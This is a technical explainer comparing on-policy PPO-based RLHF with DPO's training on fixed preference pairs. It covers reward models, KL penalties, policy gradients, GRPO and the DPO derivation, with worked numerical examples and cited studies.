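# On-policy sampling in PPO-based RLHF, and what DPO gives up by training on fixed preference pairs

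## What do PPO-based RLHF and DPO learn from?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two ways of training a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers apply them after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. In the classic form of RLHF, the model writes new responses throughout training, a second model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DPO instead trains the model on a fixed set of response pairs that were judged before training began. Both methods can start from the same judgements and have the same mathematical objective, so the main difference is the text they train on.

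Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used PPO and human comparisons to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. Labellers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023),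 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Developers adopted DPO quickly. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron-4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant of it.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

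Training on preferences usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. In that step, people write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability the model gives to those responses. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this. In reinforcement learning, the resulting model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. Developers keep a frozen copy, the reference policy, for the later stages of training.

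A demonstration shows one good response and gives no information about worse ones. Demonstrations are also expensive, and people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write a good one. The second kind of data, the preference pair, therefore records a comparison. For example, Stiennon and colleagues print a short Reddit post in which a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. In one machine-written summary, A, he has a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. In another, B, he is going cycling tomorrow on his first ever date and is nervous. If a labeller prefers B, the post, the two summaries and the label together make one preference pair.

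To turn such choices into numbers, both methods use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(B beats A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the formula follows if a labeller perceives each response's reward plus random noise (specifically Gumbel noise) and picks the higher total. The formula needs to allow for noise because labellers often disagree. Those of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another on only about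 73% of comparisons.

In RLHF, a separate network called the reward model estimates r. Developers usually take the supervised model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to minimise

loss = −log σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A))

averaged over all the pairs. If the reward model currently gives B a score of 0.2 and A a score of 0.7, it implies a 38% chance that B wins, and the loss on this pair is 0.97. The update raises B's score relative to A's. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding five points to every response would leave the loss unchanged, and the zero point is a matter of convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

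A reward model is a usable but rough approximation of labellers' preferences, and it overfits easily. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When they shuffled those pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass, so they put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch instead. They also trained reward models on some labellers' rankings and tested them on others'. The models predicted the new labellers' preferences 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training set.

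### One objective, and one pair's path through each method

A policy that chased the reward model's score alone would soon find odd text that happens to score well. RLHF therefore maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and the average is over prompts and the responses that the policy produces. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. It equals the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The number β sets the size of the penalty for this divergence. With β at 0.1, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.23 points for a response that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

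Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep stories coherent in their style tasks, where the labellers judged only style.

In PPO-based RLHF, the beach pair is used only to train the reward model, which it changes slightly. PPO training then starts with a prompt, which may have no human comparisons of its own. Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The current policy writes a complete response, called a rollout, and the reward model scores it. PPO then adjusts the policy according to that score minus the KL penalty. If the prompt is the beach post again, the policy will write a new summary C, and the comparison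 of A with B affects C only through whatever general pattern the reward model learned from it.

In PPO-based RLHF, rollouts can vastly outnumber human judgements. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million rollouts. They trained the reward model on about 5,000 human comparisons for the style tasks (roughly 400 rollouts per comparison) and 60,000 for summarisation (roughly 33 per comparison).

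DPO trains the policy directly on the same pair. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the policy that maximises the objective above, and showed that the policy's own probabilities can replace a reward model. DPO uses β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) as an implicit reward, in place of the reward model's score in the same Bradley-Terry loss. At the first step the policy and the reference policy are identical, so A and B both have an implicit reward of zero and the predicted chance that B wins is 50%. The update makes B more likely relative to A. On the next pass through the dataset, DPO uses the same A and B again and doesn't sample a new response C.

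Lambert points out that DPO, like PPO-based RLHF, fits a reward model to the preference pairs, a similarity readers often miss. RLHF then uses its reward model to search, by sampling responses that were not in the pairs and scoring them.

### Who wrote the responses, and who labelled them

Researchers usually call this the difference between online and offline training. The word "online" has caused a good deal of confusion because it conflates who wrote the responses with who labelled them.

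Ziegler and colleagues compared "online" and "offline" versions of RLHF. Both used PPO, and the policy generated fresh responses throughout training. In the online version, people also kept labelling samples from the changing policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. Stiennon and colleagues called their labelling "offline" because they sent it out in large batches, though their policies also trained on their own rollouts. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected comparisons on their latest policies and retrained everything about once a week. They called this "online" but noted that their usage was unconventional.

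The terms "on-policy" and "online" are best kept separate. Training is on-policy if the responses come from the current policy, and off-policy if they come from another model or an earlier version of the policy. Training is online if it generates and labels new responses along the way, and offline if it uses a dataset fixed beforehand. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give similar definitions in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. They also note that DPO on a fixed dataset is off-policy even if the reference policy wrote every response, because after the first update those responses come from an earlier version of the policy.

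By these definitions standard PPO is both online and on-policy, but its labels come from a reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, stress that this reward model was trained on the same preference pairs that an offline method would use. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each new attempt at a video game, for example, returns a true score, whereas a new rollout in RLHF returns only an estimate and adds no new human information. It is therefore not obvious that the extra sampling should help. Guo and colleagues add that as the policy drifts away from the models that wrote the preference data, the reward model has to score kinds of responses it was not trained on, which is another reason for doubt.

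Who labels the responses can matter even when the policy writes all of them. In the comparison by Ziegler and colleagues, people preferred the policy with continuing human labels 71% of the time on Reddit summaries, but the two versions did about equally well on the style tasks. Guo and colleagues ran DPO on the current policy's responses, using either a fixed reward model or a large language model as the labeller. The reward-model version beat the language-model version less than 30% of the time. A second language model judged this comparison, so the size of the gap deserves some caution.

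Other combinations are common, mostly because fresh human labels are expensive. *UltraFeedback* (2023) is a fixed dataset of 255,864 model-written responses with ratings from GPT-4, so running DPO on it means using old responses and old labels, with no human labeller. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a preference model on public datasets and used it in place of human labellers in repeated rounds of training. For the second DPO round of Phi-4, Microsoft mixed the model's own responses with responses from GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo and used GPT-4o to choose between them, according to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls methods that work in rounds only "partially online", since the policy keeps changing between batches of data. Guo and colleagues' version of online DPO avoids this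 by sampling two responses from the current policy at every training step and having a language model pick the better one.

| Method | Who writes the responses the policy trains on | Who labels or scores them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | The reference policy or other models, before training | People, before training |
| DPO on AI-labelled pairs | Other models, before training | A language model, before training |
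| DPO in rounds | The latest policy, sometimes with other models, once per round | A preference model or a language model, once per round |
| Online DPO | The current policy, at every step | A language model or a reward model, at every step |
| Standard PPO | The current policy, throughout | A fixed reward model that learned from earlier human labels |
| PPO with repeated human labelling | The current policy, throughout | A reward model that developers retrain on new human labels |

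### Two senses of "beyond the initial data"

Advocates of on-policy sampling often say it takes a model beyond its initial data. This can mean that the policy trains on responses that aren't in the preference dataset. PPO does this almost immediately, because a newly sampled summary of the beach post will hardly ever match A or B word for word.

It can also mean that the policy learns to produce responses that the starting model almost never produces, though a language model gives nearly any string of tokens some probability. This is much harder by sampling, because PPO can reinforce a response only after the policy has generated it. If a response had a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt and the policy did not change, two million rollouts would have about a one-in-500 chance of containing it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction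 between "effective support expansion", which brings useful behaviour within a model's practical reach, and "policy reshaping", which improves behaviour already within reach.

A response can fit one of these senses without fitting the other. The new summary C is missing from the dataset, but the starting model might well have written it. A fixed dataset can also contain responses that the starting model would almost never write, if a different or stronger model supplied them. Guo and colleagues checked this on one pair of models and found that GPT-2 Large assigned far lower probability to responses by Google's PaLM 2-S than to its own. A DPO dataset with responses from a stronger model can therefore include some that are less probable under the starting model than anything PPO is likely to sample in its first batches.

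## How does PPO turn its own samples into better responses?

When PPO training begins, the policy is a copy of the supervised model, so its first rollouts are no better than that model's responses. But some score above the policy's average, and PPO makes those more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The next batch of rollouts comes from a slightly better policy, so a response must score higher to be above average. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for simulated robots and Atari games.

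### One iteration of the loop

In each iteration, the policy writes a response to every prompt in a batch, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities. The randomness is necessary because always picking the most likely token would produce the same response to a prompt every time, leaving nothing to compare. Ouyang and colleagues sampled 512 responses per iteration. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, sampled 64 and found that generating them took more than 95% of the training time.

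The reward model then scores each response as a whole. Developers sometimes adjust this score by hand. For example, Ivison and colleagues gave a large negative reward, such as −10, to any response that hit the length limit before finishing.

Next comes the KL penalty, which PPO applies token by token. If y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it, the reward for that token is

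r_t = −β × log(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t))

and the last token also receives the reward model's score. The logarithms add up to the log ratio for the whole response, so the total penalty matches the one in the RLHF objective. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. A token that has become less likely than it was under the reference policy earns a small bonus.

One score for a whole response gives no indication of which tokens earned it. PPO therefore trains another network, the value network or "critic", which reads the prompt and the response so far and predicts the total reward still to come. The difference between what actually came and what the value network predicted is the advantage:

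Â_t = G_t − V(x, y_<t)

Here G_t is the sum of the token rewards from position t to the end, and V is the value network's prediction. Suppose the value network predicts 0.4 before the policy has written anything, and the finished response earns a total reward of 1.0. The first token then has an advantage of 0.6. If the prediction has risen to 1.1 halfway through, the next token has an advantage of −0.1, because the response turned out slightly worse than the value network predicted at that point.

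Most implementations use a smoothed version called generalised advantage estimation. It first calculates how much each token changed the expected reward, δ_t = r_t + V(x, y_≤t) − V(x, y_<t), where y_≤t includes the new token and the value after the last token is zero. It then computes the sum δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …, which reduces to the formula above when λ is 1. A smaller λ gives less weight to later changes, which makes the estimate less noisy but more dependent on the value network's accuracy. Ivison and colleagues used 0.95.

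The value network learns during the same loop, by minimising the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed. Ouyang and colleagues started it from the reward model's weights, as did Ivison and colleagues. When Ivison and colleagues enlarged their batches from 64 prompts to 512 and computed all the values at the start of each batch, training became severely unstable because the value network did not learn fast enough to supply reliable advantages. Recomputing the values before each gradient step solved the problem.

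After computing the advantages, PPO takes one or more gradient steps on the policy, discards the batch and samples again from the updated policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 256,000 rollouts over 500 iterations, so each of their 31,000 prompts came up roughly eight times, and the policy generated a new response each time.

### The policy gradient

The direction of each update comes from a formula called the policy gradient:

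gradient = average over y ~ π of [ Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) × Â_t ]

The notation y ~ π means that the current policy generates the responses. The symbol ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights, so ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) is the change in the weights that most quickly makes token y_t more likely. The advantage multiplies this change, so an advantage of 2 has twice the effect of an advantage of 1, and a negative advantage reverses the change.

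The average is over the current policy's responses because of how the derivative works out. The quantity to increase, leaving out the KL penalty, is the policy's average reward, Σ π(y|x) r(x, y), where the sum runs over every possible response. Only π depends on the weights, so the gradient of this sum is Σ ∇π(y|x) r(x, y). Since ∇π equals π × ∇ log π, that is the same as

Σ π(y|x) × ∇ log π(y|x) × r(x, y)

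which is an average over responses that the policy itself writes. Nobody could list every possible response, but a batch of rollouts gives an unbiased estimate of this average. Rollouts from a different policy would give the responses the wrong weights. If an older version of the policy wrote a certain response half the time and the current one writes it 1% of the time, a batch from the older version would count that response fifty times too heavily.

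The derivation uses the raw reward r, whereas PPO uses the advantage, which subtracts the policy's expected reward from r. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average gradient, because a policy's probabilities always add up to 1 and so can't all rise or fall together. It does greatly reduce the noise. If every reward in a batch were between 10 and 12, the raw formula would raise the probability of every sampled response, including the worst, and it would take a very large number of samples to tell which responses should become more likely. After subtracting an average of 11, the update immediately lowers the probability of a response that scored 10.

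PPO also lowers the probability of below-average samples, whereas supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of the responses in its dataset. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, call this the "negative gradient". They note that DPO has it too, since its loss lowers the probability of the rejected response relative to that of the preferred one. A method can therefore have either a negative gradient or on-policy sampling without the other.

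### Several steps on one batch

Rollouts are expensive, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the batch comes from a policy that no longer exists. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

ρ_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the batch. The ratio starts at 1 and moves away from it as training on the batch continues. PPO maximises the average over the batch of

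min( ρ_t × Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â_t )

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated the batch and its advantage is positive, raising its probability increases the objective only up to 0.12. If its advantage is negative, lowering its probability increases the objective only down to 0.08. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when the ratio has moved the wrong way. If a token with a positive advantage has dropped from 0.10 to 0.07, the unclipped term is smaller, and its gradient still pushes the probability back up.

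Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's ratio past 1.2, but updates to other tokens can still carry it past that point. Clipping still made a large difference in the original experiments, where Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without clipping or any penalty, the average score was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. With clipping at ε = 0.2, the average was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best version that used a KL penalty instead.

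In RLHF, clipping and the KL penalty both keep the policy close to another policy. Clipping compares it with π_old, which changes every iteration, so the policy can still move far in small steps over hundreds of iterations. The KL penalty limits this total distance by comparing the policy with the frozen reference policy.

Language-model developers often make little use of clipping. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 into eight minibatches and made one pass over them, so they used each rollout for a single step. Ivison and colleagues took only one step per batch because further passes destabilised training. With one step per batch, every ratio equals 1 when PPO computes the gradient, so the clip never applies and the update is just the policy gradient with a value network.

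### An example with three responses

Suppose the beach post has only three possible summaries, A, B and C. The policy writes A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, so the policy's average reward is 0.12.

PPO moves the policy by noisy gradient steps, but the effect is easier to see with an idealised, exact step. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this step, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The resulting policy best trades off reward against KL divergence from the current policy, and η controls the step size. With η at 1, A keeps its weight of 0.90, B goes from 0.09 to about 0.245 and C goes from 0.01 to about 0.201. Rescaling gives the third column below, and repeating the step gives the fourth.

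| | Start | After one exact step | After two exact steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| B (reward 1) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| C (reward 3) | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Average reward | 0.12 | 0.63 | 2.28 |
| Chance that eight rollouts include C | 8% | 73% | over 99.9% |

The last row shows why it helps to sample again after every update. At first, the chance that a batch of eight rollouts contains at least one C is 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8%. After one step, it is about 73%. The policy is therefore much more likely to learn from the second batch how good C is compared with the other responses. B's probability doubles in the first step, when B is one of the better responses, then falls in the second as C overtakes it.

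The second step measures KL divergence from the policy that the first step produced. Standard RLHF always measures it from the frozen reference policy, so the loop eventually settles. In this example, it would settle at the one-step figures if β were 1 and at the two-step figures if β were 0.5.

The exact step requires all three rewards, but PPO only has the rewards of the responses it has sampled, and about 92% of first batches contain no C. Those batches give C no direct reinforcement. C may still become slightly more likely, because any probability that A loses must go to the other responses, but nothing in the batch shows that C's reward is three times B's. If the policy didn't change, the first C would take about 13 batches on average to appear, and a much rarer response might never appear.

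Even with perfect information, a plain policy-gradient step would also favour C much less than the exact step does. Suppose each summary has its own adjustable weight. The gradient for that weight is the summary's probability times its advantage, which is 0.09 × 0.88 = 0.079 for B and 0.01 × 2.88 = 0.029 for C. B gets the larger update because the policy generates it more often. Huang and colleagues proved that in some cases plain policy-gradient training makes the best response exponentially less likely for a long time while the average reward keeps rising.

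### Responses that the policy did not sample

The three-response example treats A, B and C as separate entries in a table. A language model doesn't store responses that way, and an update on one response nearly always changes the probabilities of others.

Training on one response can make another more likely even if the policy has never sampled it, partly because responses share openings. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose B and C both begin by saying that the writer is going cycling tomorrow, and A does not. The policy writes this opening 10% of the time and continues to C in a tenth of those cases, so C has a probability of 1%. If training on B raises the probability of the opening to 20% and doesn't change how often the policy continues from it to C, C's probability doubles to 2%, although the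 policy has never sampled C.

The value network can strengthen this effect. With the rewards above and no KL penalty, the average reward after the cycling opening is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A rollout of B earns 1 point. Its opening has an advantage of 0.88 over the starting average of 0.12, but its ending has an advantage of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. PPO would reinforce the opening and discourage B's ending, and both changes would make C more likely. This depends on the value network accurately predicting the average of 1.2. If it had been trained only on B after that opening, it might well predict 1.0, and PPO would neither reinforce nor discourage B's ending.

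Responses also share the network's weights, even when they have no words in common. Huang and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which each response has a list of numerical features, φ(y), and the policy gives it a probability proportional to exp(φ(y) · θ), where the weights θ are the same for all responses. An update that reinforces B moves θ in the direction of B's features, which changes C's score, φ(C) · θ, according to how much the two sets of features overlap. If one feature recorded whether a summary mentions that this is the man's first ever date, reinforcing B would raise the score of every summary that mentions it. The three-response example is the special case in which each response has a single feature of its own, so reinforcing one doesn't change the scores of the others.

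The same sharing also affects responses to other prompts, which is essential because developers want the policy to improve on requests that never came up in training. It can also do damage. If B happens to have a breezy tone unrelated to its score, the update may make the policy breezier everywhere. Later rollouts provide a check on this, because the policy will soon write breezy responses to other prompts and the reward model will score them. The theory simplifies considerably by treating the features as frozen. In a real network they change during training, and it is hard to predict which unsampled responses an update will affect.

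### REINFORCE, GRPO and recent large models

The value network takes a lot of compute to run, and it can fail, as Ivison and colleagues found. Several methods still sample, score and reinforce responses but estimate the advantage without a value network.

REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, is the simplest. The version that Tajwar and colleagues describe treats the whole response as one action, normalises the rewards across the batch, and takes one gradient step before sampling again. It needs no clipping because the batch is never out of date. Tajwar and colleagues cite a concurrent paper by Ahmadian and colleagues, which found that REINFORCE may be enough for training on preferences, but PPO performed better with reused samples in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments.

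Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The average reward of the group does the job of the value network. *Learning Domain Knowledge in Multimodal Large Language Models through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the usual formula for the advantage of response i:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

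GRPO then uses this number in PPO's clipped objective. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, as *A Brief Overview* (2026) explains, so GRPO saves memory and computation but cannot reward a good opening separately from a bad ending. In the cycling example, it would reinforce all of B's tokens equally.

With the starting probabilities, about 43% of groups of eight beach summaries would consist entirely of A. All the rewards in such a group are equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that the same thing happens with maths problems that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong.

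The other consequence comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which rescales each group separately. In a group of seven As and one B, B's advantage is about 2.65. In a group of seven As and one C, C's advantage is also about 2.65, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the reward. The advantages therefore don't reflect that C is three times as good as B unless both appear in the same group. Some versions of GRPO avoid this. Lanchantin and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide, which would give B an advantage of 0.875 and C an advantage of 2.625 in these two groups. When they use GRPO, they also train only on fresh samples, because the proof that justifies PPO's reuse of a batch relies on a separate advantage for each token.

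Many of the large models of 2025 and 2026 use GRPO or something close to it. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO directly from the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3, and scored accuracy and format with fixed rules instead of a learned reward model. For the V4 series, which includes a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning and GRPO to train separate expert models for different domains. It then combined the experts through on-policy distillation, in which a single model learns to match them on responses it writes itself.

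Other developers have modified the objective. According to *APPO* (2026), MiniMax introduced a variant called CISPO with its M1 model, and ByteDance proposed DAPO to deal with unstable training and responses that become too similar. Moonshot AI's Kimi models use a squared-error loss, which Huang and colleagues connect to the exact step in the three-response example. After that step, the log of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one equals its reward minus a constant (0.30 in the example). The Kimi method samples responses, calculates the target log ratio for each, and trains the policy to match it. Huang and colleagues note that the developers of leading open models agree little on which objective to use.

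## What does DPO remove, and what does its loss leave undecided?

PPO searches for the policy with the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty, taking hundreds of noisy steps. For any given reward function, that policy also has an exact formula, which Rafailov and colleagues used to derive a loss that needs no such search. Although the formula assigns a definite probability to every possible response, the loss compares only the two responses in each preference pair, so it can leave the probabilities of all other responses undetermined.

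### From the RLHF objective to a classification loss

Written out for a single prompt x, the RLHF objective is

average over y ~ π of [ r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]

Now define a policy π* by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the objective becomes

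β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the one best policy. In the beach example with β at 0.5, Z is about 5.6 and π* gives A 16%, B 12% and C 72%, the same figures as after two exact steps.

Nobody can sum over every possible response to calculate Z(x), so the formula is of little direct use. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

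r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only reward differences, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. In the example, the log-ratio terms are −0.86 for A, 0.14 for B and 2.14 for C. Each is 0.86 below the true reward, so the differences between them equal the true reward differences.

The last step puts the policy being trained in place of π* and fits it to the labels, just as one would fit a reward model:

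loss = −log σ( β × log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β × log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. This is an ordinary classification loss for predicting which response the labeller chose. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function differs from a log-ratio reward only by a term that depends on the prompt alone. Such a term changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, so writing rewards as log ratios loses no generality.

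### The weight on misranked pairs

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β × w × [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ], where w = σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) )

and r̂ is the implicit reward. Training moves against this gradient, which pushes towards y_w and away from y_l. The weight w is the probability that the implicit rewards currently assign to the wrong answer. It starts at 0.5, rises to 0.88 if the rejected response is two points ahead, and falls to 0.12 if the preferred response is two points ahead. DPO therefore concentrates on the pairs that it ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

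Implicit rewards measure how much a response's probability has changed from the reference policy, so a "misranked" pair is not necessarily one where the policy writes the worse response more often. In the example, the reference policy writes A ten times as often as B, but the first weight is still 0.5 because neither probability has changed yet. Even the best policy writes A slightly more often than B.

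The weight also determines where training stops. Suppose B wins 73% of its comparisons with A, which corresponds to a one-point lead in reward. Once B's implicit reward is one point higher than A's, the comparisons that B won have a weight of 0.27 and those that A won have a weight of 0.73, so the updates cancel on average. If B wins every comparison, no updates favour A and the gap grows without limit. This case is common because most datasets have only one label per pair. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that the gap grows without limit for every positive β if no response appears in two pairs and the policy has a separate weight for each response. Changing β can slow the growth but doesn't change the policy that training approaches.

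### What disappears from training

For each preference pair, DPO needs the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and the reference policy. It needs no rollouts, because the responses already exist, and no reward-model queries, because the preference labels replace them. It also needs no value network, since each pair supplies its own comparison.

DPO also drops PPO's KL penalty, though this is less obvious because β and π_ref still appear in the loss. PPO measures the penalty on the policy's own rollouts, so if the policy starts generating a kind of response that the reference policy almost never generates, it incurs a large penalty. DPO calculates log ratios only for responses in the dataset, so the policy can drift towards other responses without incurring a penalty.

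*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) traces this to DPO's unbounded implicit reward. If a reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the best policy can gain at most 2R in reward over the reference policy, so its KL divergence from the reference can't exceed 2R/β. DPO has no such limit on KL divergence.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025) show in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* that an ideal DPO loss, averaged over all pairs of responses, splits into two parts. One raises or lowers each response's probability according to how often it beats the others. The other pulls the policy towards the reference policy and doesn't use the labels. Standard DPO estimates both parts from the labelled pairs alone. The second part then constrains only the gap between the two log-probabilities in each pair, so adding the same constant to both leaves the loss unchanged.

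### The beach example with pairs of A and B

Suppose labellers compare A with B many times, B wins 73% of the time, and nobody ever sees C. With β at 0.5, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever

π(B) / π(A) = (0.09 / 0.90) × exp(1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.74

C appears nowhere in this condition. The policies below all satisfy it.

| Share of C | Share of A | Share of B | DPO loss | RLHF objective with the true rewards |
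|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 57% | 42% | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 1.7% | 57% | 42% | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 72% | 16% | 12% | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 99% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The same comparisons provide no evidence about C for training a reward model either, but the model will still score C if PPO queries it. If it happens to give C the correct score of 3, the best policy gives C a probability of 72%. If it wrongly scores C at 0, that probability is 0.6%. RLHF can therefore be badly wrong about C, but the RLHF objective has only one solution once the reward model is trained.

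Where a DPO run ends depends on its starting point and the structure of the network. If each summary had its own adjustable weight, every update would raise B's weight, lower A's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Training would stop at the second row, with C at 1.7%. In a language model, the updates would also move C because it shares openings and features with A and B, and the loss would not measure whether that movement was an improvement.

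C's share can be settled without rollouts. Guo, Li and Chen restore the full regulariser by treating all unlabelled responses as one large response, whose probability is whatever the labelled ones leave. In this example, C would then have to gain more than A and less than B relative to the reference policy, so its share could be at most a ninth of B's. That rules out the 99% policy, but also the correct answer of 72%. Fisch and colleagues instead train an explicit reward model and fit the policy's log ratios to its scores on a fixed set of responses. They proved that this recovers the RLHF optimum if the set covers every possible pair. If C was in the set, this method would give it the share that its score implies.

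### RLHF's solutions as a subset of DPO's

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that any policy RLHF can reach by fitting a reward model to a dataset and maximising the penalised reward also minimises the DPO loss on that dataset. Some other policies also minimise the DPO loss, but RLHF can't reach them from the same data.

The first half of the proof follows from the derivation above. A policy that is optimal for a reward model has log ratios equal to that model's scores, apart from a constant for each prompt, so the two have the same loss on the preference pairs. If the reward model minimises that loss, so does the policy. DPO can therefore exploit any flaw in a reward model that PPO can.

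A policy can minimize DPO's loss even if RLHF can't produce it. Xu and colleagues showed this with an example that has three responses. The reference policy writes y1 and y2 half the time each and never writes y3. The dataset has one pair, in which y1 beats y2. If the policy gives y1 probability a and y2 probability b, the loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is positive. A policy that writes y1 10% of the time and y3 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. RLHF can't produce this policy because its formula multiplies y3's reference probability of zero by a finite number, so y3's probability stays at zero.

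The counterexample relies on that exact zero, but language models give every response some probability. In the beach example, a reward model that fitted the A and B comparisons but gave C a score of about 4.8 would make the 99% policy optimal for RLHF too. If the reward model can assign any score and the reference policy gives every response some probability, the two sets of solutions are the same. The theorem is therefore weaker support for PPO than it first appears. PPO's practical advantage must come from how well the reward model scores unfamiliar responses, and from a KL penalty that applies to them.

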